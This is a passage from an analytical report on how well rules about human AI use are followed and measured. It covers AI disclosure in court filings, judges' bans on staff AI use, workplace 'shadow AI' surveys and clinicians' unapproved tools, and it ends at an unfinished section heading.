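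The two studies' rates for lawyers and self-represented people are not directly comparable. The 13.9% covers complaints up to September 2025, while the 18% is for early 2026. In Shah and Levy's mixed sample, the detector flagged 30 of 600 complaints (5%) from 2023 to 2025. The higher figure for self-represented plaintiffs suggests that they use AI more than lawyers do, but the studies also used different detectors and covered different types of case.

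State court filings may contain even more AI text. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. They calibrated their detectors for legal documents because ordinary detectors perform poorly on legal vocabulary and boilerplate.

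None of these figures measures how often filers broke rules on AI use, because the researchers did not sort the complaints by which rule applied or check whether the filers had disclosed using AI.

### A disclosure rule that almost nobody followed

The Federal Court of Canada has counted declarations of AI-generated content, but not actual AI use. Since December 2023, it has required lawyers and self-represented people to declare any AI-generated content in documents they prepare for a case. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner explained the rule. People must declare that they asked an LLM for the leading cases, even if they then verified each one, or that they had an LLM translate a text. They do not have to declare using a grammar checker.

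The court had received two declarations when the video came out in November 2024. Chief Justice Paul Crampton put the number for all of 2024 at "three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. He said people were either not using AI, unaware of the rule or deliberately ignoring it.

The first explanation can't account for much. If only 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated content, the court should have received about 280 declarations, and the four it received would mean that 1.4% of those who had to declare did so. If the rate was 3.5%, as in Shah and Levy's American sample for the same year, the court should have received 980. Because so few filers declared, the share of filings that broke the rule was nearly the same as the share with AI use that the rule covers, whatever that was.

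Lawyers' use of AI in court filings may have been high. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) reports Crampton's remark that more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI. But people at such events may be unusually interested in AI, and those who raise their hands may not have used it in a filing.

Not knowing the rule is a better excuse for a self-represented person than for a lawyer, whose job includes knowing the court's requirements. The court's count does not separate the two groups, so it can't show how much of the non-compliance is deliberate.

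Macintosh Zheng recommends promising that judges will not hold a declaration against anyone. The Federal Court made that promise in May 2024 but had received only two declarations six months later, so the promise is evidently not enough. It also can't bind opposing lawyers. Yeary points out that disclosures give them a "roadmap" for challenging a filing, which is a good reason not to disclose.

Lawyers risked little by not declaring AI use. In June 2025 the court ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 for failing to declare it, the court's first penalty of this kind against a lawyer personally. The court discovered the AI use only because the filing cited two fake cases. If the lawyer had checked the citations, the breach would probably have gone unnoticed.

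### How to measure compliance with disclosure rules

No published study appears to have compared AI text in filings with the filers' own declarations of AI use. The Northern District of Texas would be a good place for one, because its rule gives declarations a fixed heading and position, so software can find them. The rule covers briefs, so the study would have to use those instead of the complaints that existing federal studies examined. It should draw the briefs at random from the court's full records, not a volunteer archive, and sample lawyers and self-represented people separately. Judge Kacsmaryk's cases also need separate treatment, because he has his own certification order.

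Researchers could compare briefs from the Northern District of Texas with briefs from nearby federal districts that have no disclosure rule, leaving out judges such as Olvera who have their own orders. They would sample briefs from before and after the Texas rule took effect. If AI text grew more slowly in the Northern District than in the comparison districts, the rule probably discouraged some AI use. Researchers could also use the comparison districts to measure how many people disclose AI use without being told to.

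Suppose the researchers collect 2,050 briefs that came under the rule, and 50 declare AI use. They run the other 2,000 through a detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 227, or 11.35%. The correction for test errors gives

(11.35% − 1%) / (70% − 1%) = 15%

About 300 of the 2,000 briefs therefore contain undeclared AI text. The breach rate is 300 out of 2,050 briefs, or 14.6%. Only 50 of the 350 briefs that needed a declaration (14%) have one.

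Researchers should measure the AI detector's false positive rate on briefs filed before ChatGPT's release, separately for lawyers and self-represented people. They should remove quotations and standard passages before running the detector, because a brief can contain long stretches of text that its author did not write.

The detector's sensitivity matters more here. If it were 50% instead of 70%, the estimate for the 2,000 briefs would rise from 15% to 21%. The Texas rule offers an unusual way to measure sensitivity. A judge can order people who declared AI use to identify the parts they prepared with it, and researchers could check how many of those parts the detector flags. But people who conceal AI use probably edit its output more, so the measured sensitivity would still be too high for concealed use.

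No detector can identify a brief whose author used an LLM only to find cases or test an argument. To count these breaches, a court would need records of AI use. Magistrate Judge Kang, in the Northern District of California, already requires parties to keep a record of which text in a filing came from generative AI. A court could extend that requirement to cover AI use in research, and ask a random sample of filers for their records, including filers who did not declare any AI use. Filers could still withhold records, but they would have to lie in response to a judge's direct request.

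## Judges' chambers: bans on staff use and what judges can know about them

American federal judges largely decide whether their own staff may use AI to research the law and help draft the opinions and orders that the judges sign. The staff of a judge's office, or chambers, usually include law clerks, many of them recent law graduates, and sometimes student interns. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff in July 2025, but it consists of general suggestions and allows them to experiment with AI tools. New York's state courts, by contrast, adopted a single policy for the whole system that October, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025).

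### How many judges ban AI

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, drew a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges and emailed them a short survey in December 2025. They received 112 replies (22.3%). Of these judges, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. None of this use counts as a breach here, because the only rules the survey asked about were those that judges set for their staff. Of the 112 judges, 108 answered about those rules.

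| Rule on AI use by staff | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 8 | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 28 | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 19 | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 22 | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 26 | 24.1% |
| No one works in chambers | 5 | 4.6% |

With only 108 replies, the 20.4% figure has a standard error of √(0.204 × 0.796 / 108), or 3.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 28%.

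That interval is valid only if the judges who answered were a random selection of those asked, and 394 of the 502 did not answer this question. If 40% of those 394 ban AI, the share in the whole sample is 36%. If only 10% do, it is 12%. Both figures lie outside the interval, and both are plausible. Bans may be more common among nonrespondents, because judges who avoid AI may also ignore surveys about it. Four judges replied only by email to say that they did not use AI in their work, so they never reached the question about staff. But bans may be less common among nonrespondents if some judges answered because they feel strongly that AI has no place in a court.

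Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to reply and among the least likely to ban AI. Only 6.7% did so, compared with about 26% of both magistrate and district judges. Weighting each type of judge by its share of the federal judiciary corrects for this imbalance and raises the overall share banning AI from 20.4% to about 22%.

The survey's timing may matter more, because it opened about six weeks after two federal judges publicly admitted that their staff had used AI on error-ridden orders. One respondent gave such incidents as the reason for not exploring AI further, and others may have banned it for the same reason. The share of judges with a ban could easily have changed since.

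The survey's categories also fit judges' rules poorly. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use AI for legal research on Westlaw, a legal database, so the rule limits AI use rather than banning it. Another, who chose "permitted and encouraged", has a firm policy against letting AI write any part of an order or opinion. A third reported having no official policy but does not allow staff to use AI to draft court documents or conduct legal analysis. Staff could therefore breach a rule on AI in many more than 20.4% of chambers, though fewer than 20.4% may ban AI entirely.

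### Judges answering for their staff

Jaitley and colleagues surveyed judges, not clerks or interns, and asked them what other people in their chambers used AI for. The most commonly reported use was legal research, which 39.8% of judges chose, while 45% said their staff did not use AI for work.

Anyone using these answers to study breaches would at least need to separate the judges who ban AI from the rest, but Jaitley and colleagues did not publish that breakdown. They grouped the judges' written comments by rule, but most of those comments describe what staff may do rather than what they have done. About 59 judges chose an answer other than "They don't use AI in their work", and these could include all 22 judges with a formal prohibition or none of them.

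Even a cross-tabulation would reveal little, because judges who discover a breach will normally stop it. Few judges would report that their staff currently use AI despite a ban, however common that is. Judges who did report AI use would often mean something they allow, such as the research tools in Westlaw.

Judges also had to answer the question without an "I don't know" option. Two who were unsure evidently chose "Other" and explained. Any other unsure judges may have chosen "They don't use AI in their work", so the 45% probably includes some who only assumed that their staff didn't use it. One judge described the rule instead of what staff do, writing that chambers policy allows staff the same uses of AI as the judge. Another knew that a clerk had asked an AI tool for a legal memo, in which 10 of the 11 cited cases were fake, but did not know which tool.

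Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's AI use than to over-report it. Some judges gave inconsistent answers even about their own use. Of the 69 who reported using a named AI tool, 15 chose "I don't use AI in my work" two questions later.

When a supervisor answers for other people, a breach has to pass two filters before it appears in the results:

share of supervisors reporting a breach = share with a breach among their staff × share of those who know of it × share of those who admit it

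Suppose staff have broken the rule in 40% of the chambers that ban AI. If one in ten of the judges in those chambers knows about it, and half of the judges who know report it in the survey, only 2% of all judges with a ban will report a breach. In a group of 22 judges with bans, there is a 64% chance that none will report a breach and compliance will appear complete.

Judges' answers about staff use are more informative where AI is allowed, because staff have no reason to hide their use. Comparing answers from chambers with and without a ban would therefore make bans look more effective than they are. The survey of ICML's reviewers had a similar bias, though the reviewers knew whether they had used AI.

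### Two incidents in 2025

On 30 June 2025 the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, released an opinion in a securities lawsuit. It misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included invented quotations. A defence lawyer listed the errors in a letter, and Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The cause became public in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether AI was involved. In a letter written for Grassley and addressed to the courts' Administrative Office, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research "without authorization, without disclosure" and against chambers policy.

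That policy forbade using generative AI to research or draft opinions and orders. Neals distinguishes generative AI from the AI built into ordinary research tools, which users cannot avoid. By his account, the ban existed before the error, but he had told staff and interns about it only verbally. After the error, he put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of draft opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) could be read as saying that he introduced the ban only then.

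If Neals's account is right, the intern's use was a breach. It is the only public account, and because the rule was verbal, there is no document to check it against. The law school also told Neals that the student had violated the school's own strict policy against generative AI in internships. Neals does not name the school. Two bans therefore applied to the same research, and Neals does not mention anyone discovering the breach before the defence lawyer complained.

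The other incident is harder to classify. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order with serious factual errors. The defendants asked for corrections, and he replaced the order three days later. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025), Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to explain them. In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) acknowledged that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the case file.

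In the letter, Wingate says that his office had no rules about litigants' use of generative AI, but he does not mention whether any rule applied to his staff. The Washington Times (2025) reported his statement without the limit to litigants. The courts' interim guidance did not apply, because it came out 11 days after the order. Without evidence of a rule, nobody can count the clerk's AI use as a breach. Wingate did not announce a ban afterwards, but he now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to print all cited cases and attach them to the final version.

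Both judges wrote that the published document was an early draft that had skipped the usual review, which includes checking citations. That review would probably have removed the errors, and no outsider would then have had reason to suspect AI. In a survey the day before the opinion came out, Neals could have honestly answered that he banned AI and that his staff did not use it.

Some judges blame breaches partly on habit. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who trains other judges to use AI, told Bloomberg Government that students who learned to write with AI "may come into your chambers thinking that's fine". This supports telling staff the rule clearly, but it does not explain the Neals case if the intern had heard the rule. Fear of punishment may also keep judges from learning about breaches. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues wrote that getting caught would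 probably lead to dismissal. That risk may deter some staff from using AI, but it gives those who use it anyway a strong reason to keep quiet.

### Looking for AI text in published opinions

Opinions are public, so researchers could run a text detector on them without asking anyone in chambers. No study appears to have done this and published its error rates. The closest, Atkinson and O'Bryan's *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), used the detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources, none of which was a court. The average share of AI text was near zero in 2021. By early 2026 it had reached 5% in the American sources (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%) and 7% in the Chinese ones. The paper cites an informal analysis of federal court opinions that Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, posted on social media in March 2026, but gives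 no figures from it.

The false positive rate for opinions might well be low, since Pangram flagged only one of the 800 older complaints that Shah and Levy tested. Researchers could measure it properly on opinions from before ChatGPT, since many of today's judges wrote large numbers of them. Sensitivity would be harder to establish because clerks often write in their judge's style, so researchers should also test the detector on AI drafts that imitate a judge's earlier opinions. Epoch AI's tests of three commercial detectors include this kind of imitation.

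To calculate a breach rate, researchers would also need to know the rule in each judge's chambers, and Judge Neals's rule was not written down. Judges named legal research as their staff's main use of AI, and a detector would miss most of that use. Neals's intern used ChatGPT for research, so if the intern wrote the draft unaided, a detector should have classified the opinion as human-written.

### What a survey of clerks would need

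Clerks and interns know what they did, so researchers measuring breaches would have to question them directly. The researchers would also have to ask both the judge and the clerk what the rule was, because the two may disagree, especially if the rule was spoken. They could then calculate one breach rate from the judges' rules and another from the rules as the clerks understood them. If the first were much higher, many breaches would be due to misunderstanding.

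Researchers should ask clerks about particular tools and tasks, since a fifth of the judges who used AI tools then denied using AI. For example, researchers could ask whether a clerk used ChatGPT to research the last opinion they worked on, and separately whether they used Westlaw's AI features.

Clerks' anonymity is unusually difficult to protect because each judge has only a few. If a judge with two clerks learned that one had admitted to a breach, the judge could soon work out which. Researchers should therefore recruit clerks through their law schools rather than through the judge, preferably just after they leave the job, and publish only combined totals for many chambers. Former clerks can no longer lose the job, but they may still depend on the judge for a reference. Indirect questioning could protect them further, though it requires a larger sample.

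The sample would have to be large anyway. If a quarter of clerks under a ban had broken it, measuring that share to within five percentage points would take about 288 replies:

1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² ≈ 288

If only a fifth of clerks work under a ban, a survey of all clerks would need about 1,400 replies to include 288 who do. At the judges' response rate of 22.3%, that would take over 6,000 invitations. Finding the judges with bans first and inviting only their clerks would take about 1,300. But if the survey's 20.4% is right, only about 355 federal judges have a formal prohibition, so researchers would have to invite three or four clerks for each, and many judges don't employ that many at once. The researchers would need a better response rate or clerks from several years. They would also need somewhat more replies if clerks in the same chambers tend to behave alike.

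Surveying judges and clerks from the same chambers would show how much the judges miss. Suppose clerks reported a breach in 30% of the chambers with a ban, and judges reported one in only 3%, all of which were among that 30%. The judges' answers would then have a sensitivity of at most 10%, and less if clerks in other chambers had breached the ban without reporting it.

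## Office work: how the wording of a survey changes the answer

Pollsters have asked office workers about their own AI use, whereas federal judges had to answer for their staff. The best-known results range from about a quarter of workers to two-thirds, largely because the surveys asked different questions and counted different people. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell software, computers or training, and many are about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved. Using such tools does not necessarily break a rule, because the employer may never have banned them.

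### Five surveys

The highest figure comes from PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. Its *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) describes a Wakefield Research poll of 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All worked outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

In *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, Section, which sells AI training, looked separately at companies that ban AI. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Lenovo announced the results in *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers, accountants and governments,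 surveyed professionals in many industries, and Butler (2026) reports the findings in *Shadow AI in government*.

In the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries, of whom 32,352 were working. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but a University of Melbourne team ran it independently.

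| Survey | What people reported | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | Having used AI at work although they believed company policy did not allow it | Office professionals who had ever used AI for work | 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Having ever used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | Employees who use AI at work | 44% |
| Section | Using AI regularly | Knowledge workers at companies that ban AI | 43% |
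| Lenovo | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | Workers | 20% to 33% |
| Butler | Using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | Government professionals | 27% |

Gillespie and colleagues published their question, which began "At your work, how often have you…". The wording in the other rows is based on sponsors' or reporters' descriptions of the answers and may differ from what people were asked. PagerDuty's report, for example, does not include the questionnaire.

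### Forbidden, unapproved, unsupervised or concealed

Only the first three rows of the table are about breaking a rule, and PagerDuty's row depends on what people believed the rule was. Many employees don't know what the rule is. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 56% of employees who use AI had used it at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

Unapproved use of AI includes much more than forbidden use. In a survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal research services, 53% of professionals used generative AI without formal approval. But 28% said their organisation had no policy on it, and 42% weren't sure, so at most 30% knew of one. Even if all of that 30% used AI without approval, at least 23% of respondents did so and didn't know of any policy.

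Whether a tool was approved also means less for senior staff. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a survey in which 65% of decision-makers used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of other employees, but some of those decision-makers could presumably have approved the tools themselves.

"Without oversight" describes what the IT department can see or manage. HRD reports that 22% of the AI users in Lenovo's survey had an employer that provided no AI tools. The tools they used were probably outside the IT department's control, even if nobody objected to them. But an employee can break the company's data rules under full oversight, for example by entering client records into its approved chatbot when the rules forbid it.

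Lichtenberg (2025), in *'AI shame' is running rampant in the corporate sector*, reports that 48.8% of more than 1,000 US workers had hidden their AI use to avoid judgement. This does not show that they broke a rule, because people can be embarrassed about permitted use, and hiding it is a breach only where a disclosure rule applies.

### "Ever", "regularly" and the missing non-users

The surveys by PagerDuty and by Gillespie and colleagues counted anyone who had ever broken a rule. This can greatly overstate how many people break one now. Suppose each employee has a 5% chance of breaking the rule in any month, independent of other months. After two years, 71% will have broken it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁴), although only 5% do so in a given month.

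In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, the 44% who had contravened policy include 13% who had done so "rarely" and 31% who had done so at least "sometimes". "Regular" use can also include infrequent use. Section counts 43% of workers under a ban as regular users, but only about 6% used AI daily, another 17% used it at least weekly, and the remaining 20% used it less than once a week. Gillespie and colleagues count 58% of employees as regular users of AI at work, including people who use it every few months.

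Who is counted matters as much. PagerDuty's 66% excludes people who had never used AI for work and so could not have broken a rule against it. If 80% of the sample had used AI for work, that 66% would be 53% of all office professionals. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 27% of employees never used AI at work, so 44% of AI users is about 32% of all employees.

### People under a ban

Calculating a breach rate for a ban requires counting everyone under the ban, including those who obey it by not using AI. Of the five headline figures, only Section's does this. It is still a rough estimate because Section relies on employees to know whether their company bans AI, and some may have had an exemption or misunderstood the rule. The 43% may also leave out some people who use AI only occasionally.

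Gillespie and colleagues also grouped employees by their organisation's AI policy. Among AI users who said their organisation banned generative AI, 67% reported breaking policy or doing something related, such as uploading company information to a public AI tool. The share was 56% where a policy guided AI use and 33% where there was no policy. Only 6% of employees reported a ban.

The 67% leaves out people who complied by using no AI, so it is not the breach rate of those bans. If half the employees under a ban used no AI, about 34% of all employees under the ban would have reported the behaviour. Some of the reported behaviour also cannot have breached a rule on AI, because a third of AI users in organisations with no AI policy reported it too. Those users may have broken general rules on confidentiality or copyright.

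Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the difference between 67% and 33% means outright bans may be ineffective. But a ban turns ordinary AI use into a violation, so people can behave the same way under a ban as under no policy and still report more violations under the ban. Testing a ban's effect requires comparing people's actual AI use with and without the ban.

Section's figures allow that comparison, and they don't support its conclusion that "Banning it doesn't work". At companies with no stated position on AI, 64% of employees used it, compared with 43% under a ban. That is a third less use under the ban. The ban may not deserve the credit, because companies that ban AI differ from those that ignore the subject. Section itself notes that industries with sensitive data, such as healthcare and finance, have more reason to impose bans. (Surveys of clinicians raise further problems.)

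Help Net Security reports that nearly a third of employees say they would continue using AI even if workplace rules prohibited it and they risked disciplinary action. Because the ban is hypothetical, this figure does not measure how many employees break an actual ban.

### What the sponsor wants to know

A company that sells a remedy for uncontrolled AI use benefits from a high figure, and it can get one without falsifying anything. It can ask whether people have ever used AI this way, define the behaviour as using anything not formally approved, and calculate the percentage only among people who use AI. It can then leave these details out of the headline. PagerDuty reported 66% of AI users as "66% of Office Professionals" in its headline. Lenovo's headline is that 70% of AI is uncontrolled, but its survey found that more than 70% of employees use AI weekly and that up to a third do so beyond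 IT oversight.

Sponsors can also change the meaning of independent research when they report it. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) presents the 44% as a share of all employees and as evidence of widespread shadow AI. But the survey question was about contravening policies, which people can do with approved tools.

Another PagerDuty result gives reason to doubt the survey's answers. Of those who had used AI against what they believed was policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. That would mean employers had formally sanctioned about 32% of all the AI users in the survey (0.66 × 0.48). It seems unlikely that so many large companies detected the use and acted on it. Some respondents may have agreed with whatever the questionnaire offered. Gillespie and colleagues reduced this risk by removing people who failed attention checks or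 answered implausibly fast.

Employers' own surveys can err in the opposite direction. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) examined 11 teams in a software organisation. Employees who knew the AI policy could answer "Yes, and follows it" on the form, but there was no option for those who knew the policy and broke it. The organisation had commissioned the study and employed the interviewer, so employees had little reason to volunteer a breach.

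### Asking about other people

Researchers can look for under-reporting by asking people about their peers as well as themselves. Ling, Kale and Imas did this with 338 University of Chicago students in *Underreporting of AI use*, the survey behind the 30-point gap that KQED reported. About 60% of the students said they used AI, compared with about 90% for their peers. (The researchers call this indirect questioning, although it does not hide anyone's answer.)

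Imas argues in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the true rate is much closer to 90%, but acknowledges that nobody has checked what the students did. The argument rests partly on a second survey, in which other students mostly attributed the gap to reluctance to admit AI use. Their answers are informed opinions about why people might lie and don't measure how many did. One respondent instead thought that a small group of heavy users had led everyone else to overestimate AI use, according to The Hechinger Report, which notes that students also overestimate how much their peers drink.

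The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student used AI, and Imas describes a question about "a representative friend", so the figure may not be an estimate of how many students use AI. If 60% of students use AI, then the typical student uses it. With everyone answering truthfully, 60% would say that they use AI themselves and 100% would say that the typical student does.

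*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study at a liberal arts college, asked students what percentage of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average estimate was 64.5%, and 62.0% of students said they had used AI themselves at least occasionally during the semester. The questions don't match exactly, since the second included use outside schoolwork, but the small gap suggests that large under-reporting is not universal.

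Surveys of office workers could overstate or understate AI use. Imas notes that where employers encourage AI, people who don't use it may claim that they do. Employees under a ban have a reason to hide their use. Because the bias could go in either direction, a correction calculated from data on students could make an estimate for office workers less accurate.

Questions about colleagues also count the same breach many times. Gillespie and colleagues found that 47% of employees who use AI had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. If one person in an office of 20 breaks the rule and everyone hears about it, the breach rate is 5%, but 95% of the office can report a colleague's breach. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that other common ways of encouraging honest answers can confuse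 people or make a question seem more sensitive.

### What computer logs add and miss

Logs do not depend on honest answers. Netskope, a security company, analyses traffic from its customers' systems. Its report *An AI Reality Check* found that 44% of employees use at least one AI application each week, up from 19% a year earlier. Lenovo's survey put weekly use at over 70%. The two samples cover different companies, so the difference does not show how much use the logs missed or how much people overstated their use.

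Company logs miss AI use on personal phones. This may matter a great deal, because half of PagerDuty's respondents had used personal devices to complete work with AI. Logs can also miss AI built into approved software. Butler points out that ordinary network monitoring may not distinguish such use from normal work on the same platform.

Most published figures from logs don't show how many people broke the rules. TechCentral.ie reports Netskope's finding that 47% of employees using generative AI did so through personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier, but this isn't a breach if the employer allows personal accounts. Netskope's count of sensitive data sent to AI applications is closer to a count of breaches, because it covers violations of data policies. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* puts it at 223 incidents a month in the average organisation, but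 one person could be responsible for many of them.

The share of conversations on personal accounts can also differ widely from the share of employees who use those accounts. Gomez (2026) reports in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* that nearly half of workplace AI conversations take place on personal accounts. But Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* finds that a small share of users accounts for a disproportionate amount of AI activity. Suppose ten employees have 50 conversations each on personal accounts, and 90 have six each on company accounts. Then 48% of the conversations would be on personal accounts, but only 10% of the employees would use them.

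Security companies rarely publish the error rates behind such figures, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents and tests an open-source program for detecting AI agents, programs that let an LLM carry out actions on the user's computer. Every hour, the detection program checks which processes are connected to known AI services, what software is installed and what has recently run.

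Detection depends on the connection to an AI service, because an agent can otherwise look just like ordinary software. Canale and Soulis tested 12 artificial agents alongside "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to services without AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. The full detection program flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most of its five runs. All the tests took place on a single workstation, so they don't establish error rates for a real company.

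About one in three of the program's scans detected an agent that ran only intermittently. If scans are independent, eight hourly scans would have a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of catching someone who used such an agent all day, but a single scan would have only a one-in-three chance of catching someone who used it for one hour. The program therefore finds habitual users far more reliably than occasional ones. It could help enforce a total ban, but because it never reads content, it could not detect the use of a permitted tool for a forbidden task.

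Researchers can get fuller records from volunteers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses data from US households that let the research company Comscore record all their browsing on a particular computer. These records can include AI use on a home computer that an employer never sees, but not on a phone. Donated chat histories, which *LLMs as Oracles* compared with people's self-reports, could cover phones too if someone uses the same account on every device. But employees who know they have broken a ban have little reason to volunteer records that show it.

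## Medicine: unapproved AI tools in clinical work

Office workers mostly answer to their employer for how they use AI, but clinicians must also follow privacy law, medical device law and the rules of their professional regulators. A doctor can therefore break a rule even if the hospital has never mentioned AI. However, a nurse whose hospital hasn't approved ChatGPT may not be breaking any rule by asking it how a drug works. Surveys of clinicians have mostly counted the use of unapproved tools, and very little of the evidence measures rule-breaking.

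### Privacy law, device law and local policy

Rules against putting patients' details into public chatbots come mainly from privacy law. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation sets strict conditions for processing health data. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable records on its behalf. Whether a clinician breaks these laws depends on what they type. For example, a clinician can ask a chatbot what could cause a certain rash, but adding the patient's name and date of birth could break the law.

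Under European Union device law, software intended for diagnosis or treatment counts as a medical device and must pass a conformity assessment before clinical use. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) argue that because ChatGPT has not passed one, physicians who use it for clinical reasoning do so without authorisation, whatever their hospital's policy. They accept that using it for administrative work is legal.

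British regulators put less weight on what the doctor does with the tool. According to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025), the medicines regulator would probably require registration of a product whose developer claimed it was suitable for medical settings, but most LLM developers make no such claim. The General Medical Council, which registers doctors, tells them to use their professional judgement. Asking ChatGPT the same question could therefore count as a breach in Sweden, as the Swedish researchers interpret the rules, but not in Britain.

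Hospitals and clinics also set their own AI policies, which their staff often don't know. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* found that 94% of the American medical students and junior doctors who responded to its survey were unaware or unsure of the AI policy at the health system where they practised. Only 49 of the 347 trainees responded, but the rest were probably no better informed.

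### What the surveys counted

Five surveys from 2025 and 2026 measured AI use in very different samples. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs) through a website for doctors. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports answers from 2,108 GPs to an annual survey by their professional body. In the United States, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, emailed a survey to all 70 clinicians in one hospital's general inpatient team. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, recruited 1,136 nurses from a commercial online panel. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools to hospitals, surveyed 518 healthcare providers and administrators.

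| Survey | Out of | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues | 35 GPs whose employer had prohibited generative AI | 43% had ever used it in clinical practice | Use by people under a ban, though perhaps before the ban |
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 providers and administrators | 17% had used an unauthorised tool | Use of an unapproved tool |
| Nuffield Trust | 2,108 GPs | 15% use tools they obtained themselves | Use of a tool the practice did not supply |
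| Bagla and colleagues | 54 hospital clinicians | 67% use AI in clinical work | Use where the hospital endorsed no tool |
| Carter | 369 nurses who said their workplace had no AI policy | 63% had used AI for work in the past year | Use where no policy exists |

Blease and colleagues and Carter did not publish the percentages of 43% and 63%, but their statistical results allow a reconstruction.

### GPs under a ban

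Only the 43% figure concerns people under a ban. In January 2025, Blease and colleagues asked GPs whether they had ever purposely used generative AI to assist with any aspect of clinical practice, and 249 (25%) said yes. When asked whether their employer had prohibited its use in the last 12 months, 35 said yes, 913 said no and 57 were unsure.

GPs who reported a prohibition were more likely to have used AI. The published evidence for this is a chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts in a table depart from what chance would produce if two things were unrelated. Its value was 5.869 among the 938 GPs who gave their gender and were sure about the prohibition. Fifteen users among 35 GPs under a prohibition (43%) and 223 among the other 903 (25%) would produce exactly that value:

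938 × (15 × 680 − 20 × 223)² / (35 × 903 × 238 × 700) = 5.869

So few GPs were under a prohibition that the 95% confidence interval for the 43% runs from about 28% to 59%. The figure may also overstate the breach rate, because some of the use may predate the ban or involve a tool that the ban did not cover. The question about an employer's ban makes little sense for the 44% of respondents who were partners, because they own their practices.

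Bans probably did not make these GPs use more AI. Some employers may have introduced a ban because their staff were already using AI, and GPs who use it have more reason to find out the rule. The difference could also be due to chance, since Blease and colleagues ran several such tests and warn that this raises the risk of a false finding.

A second study could provide a larger number. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, surveyed 766 people in 30 countries. Of these, 418 (54.6%) had used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice, and 63 (8.2%) said their employer or professional organisation had prohibited it. The paper doesn't report how many people were in both groups, which could be anywhere from none to all 63, but the researchers could count them from their existing data.

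### Unapproved tools and missing policies

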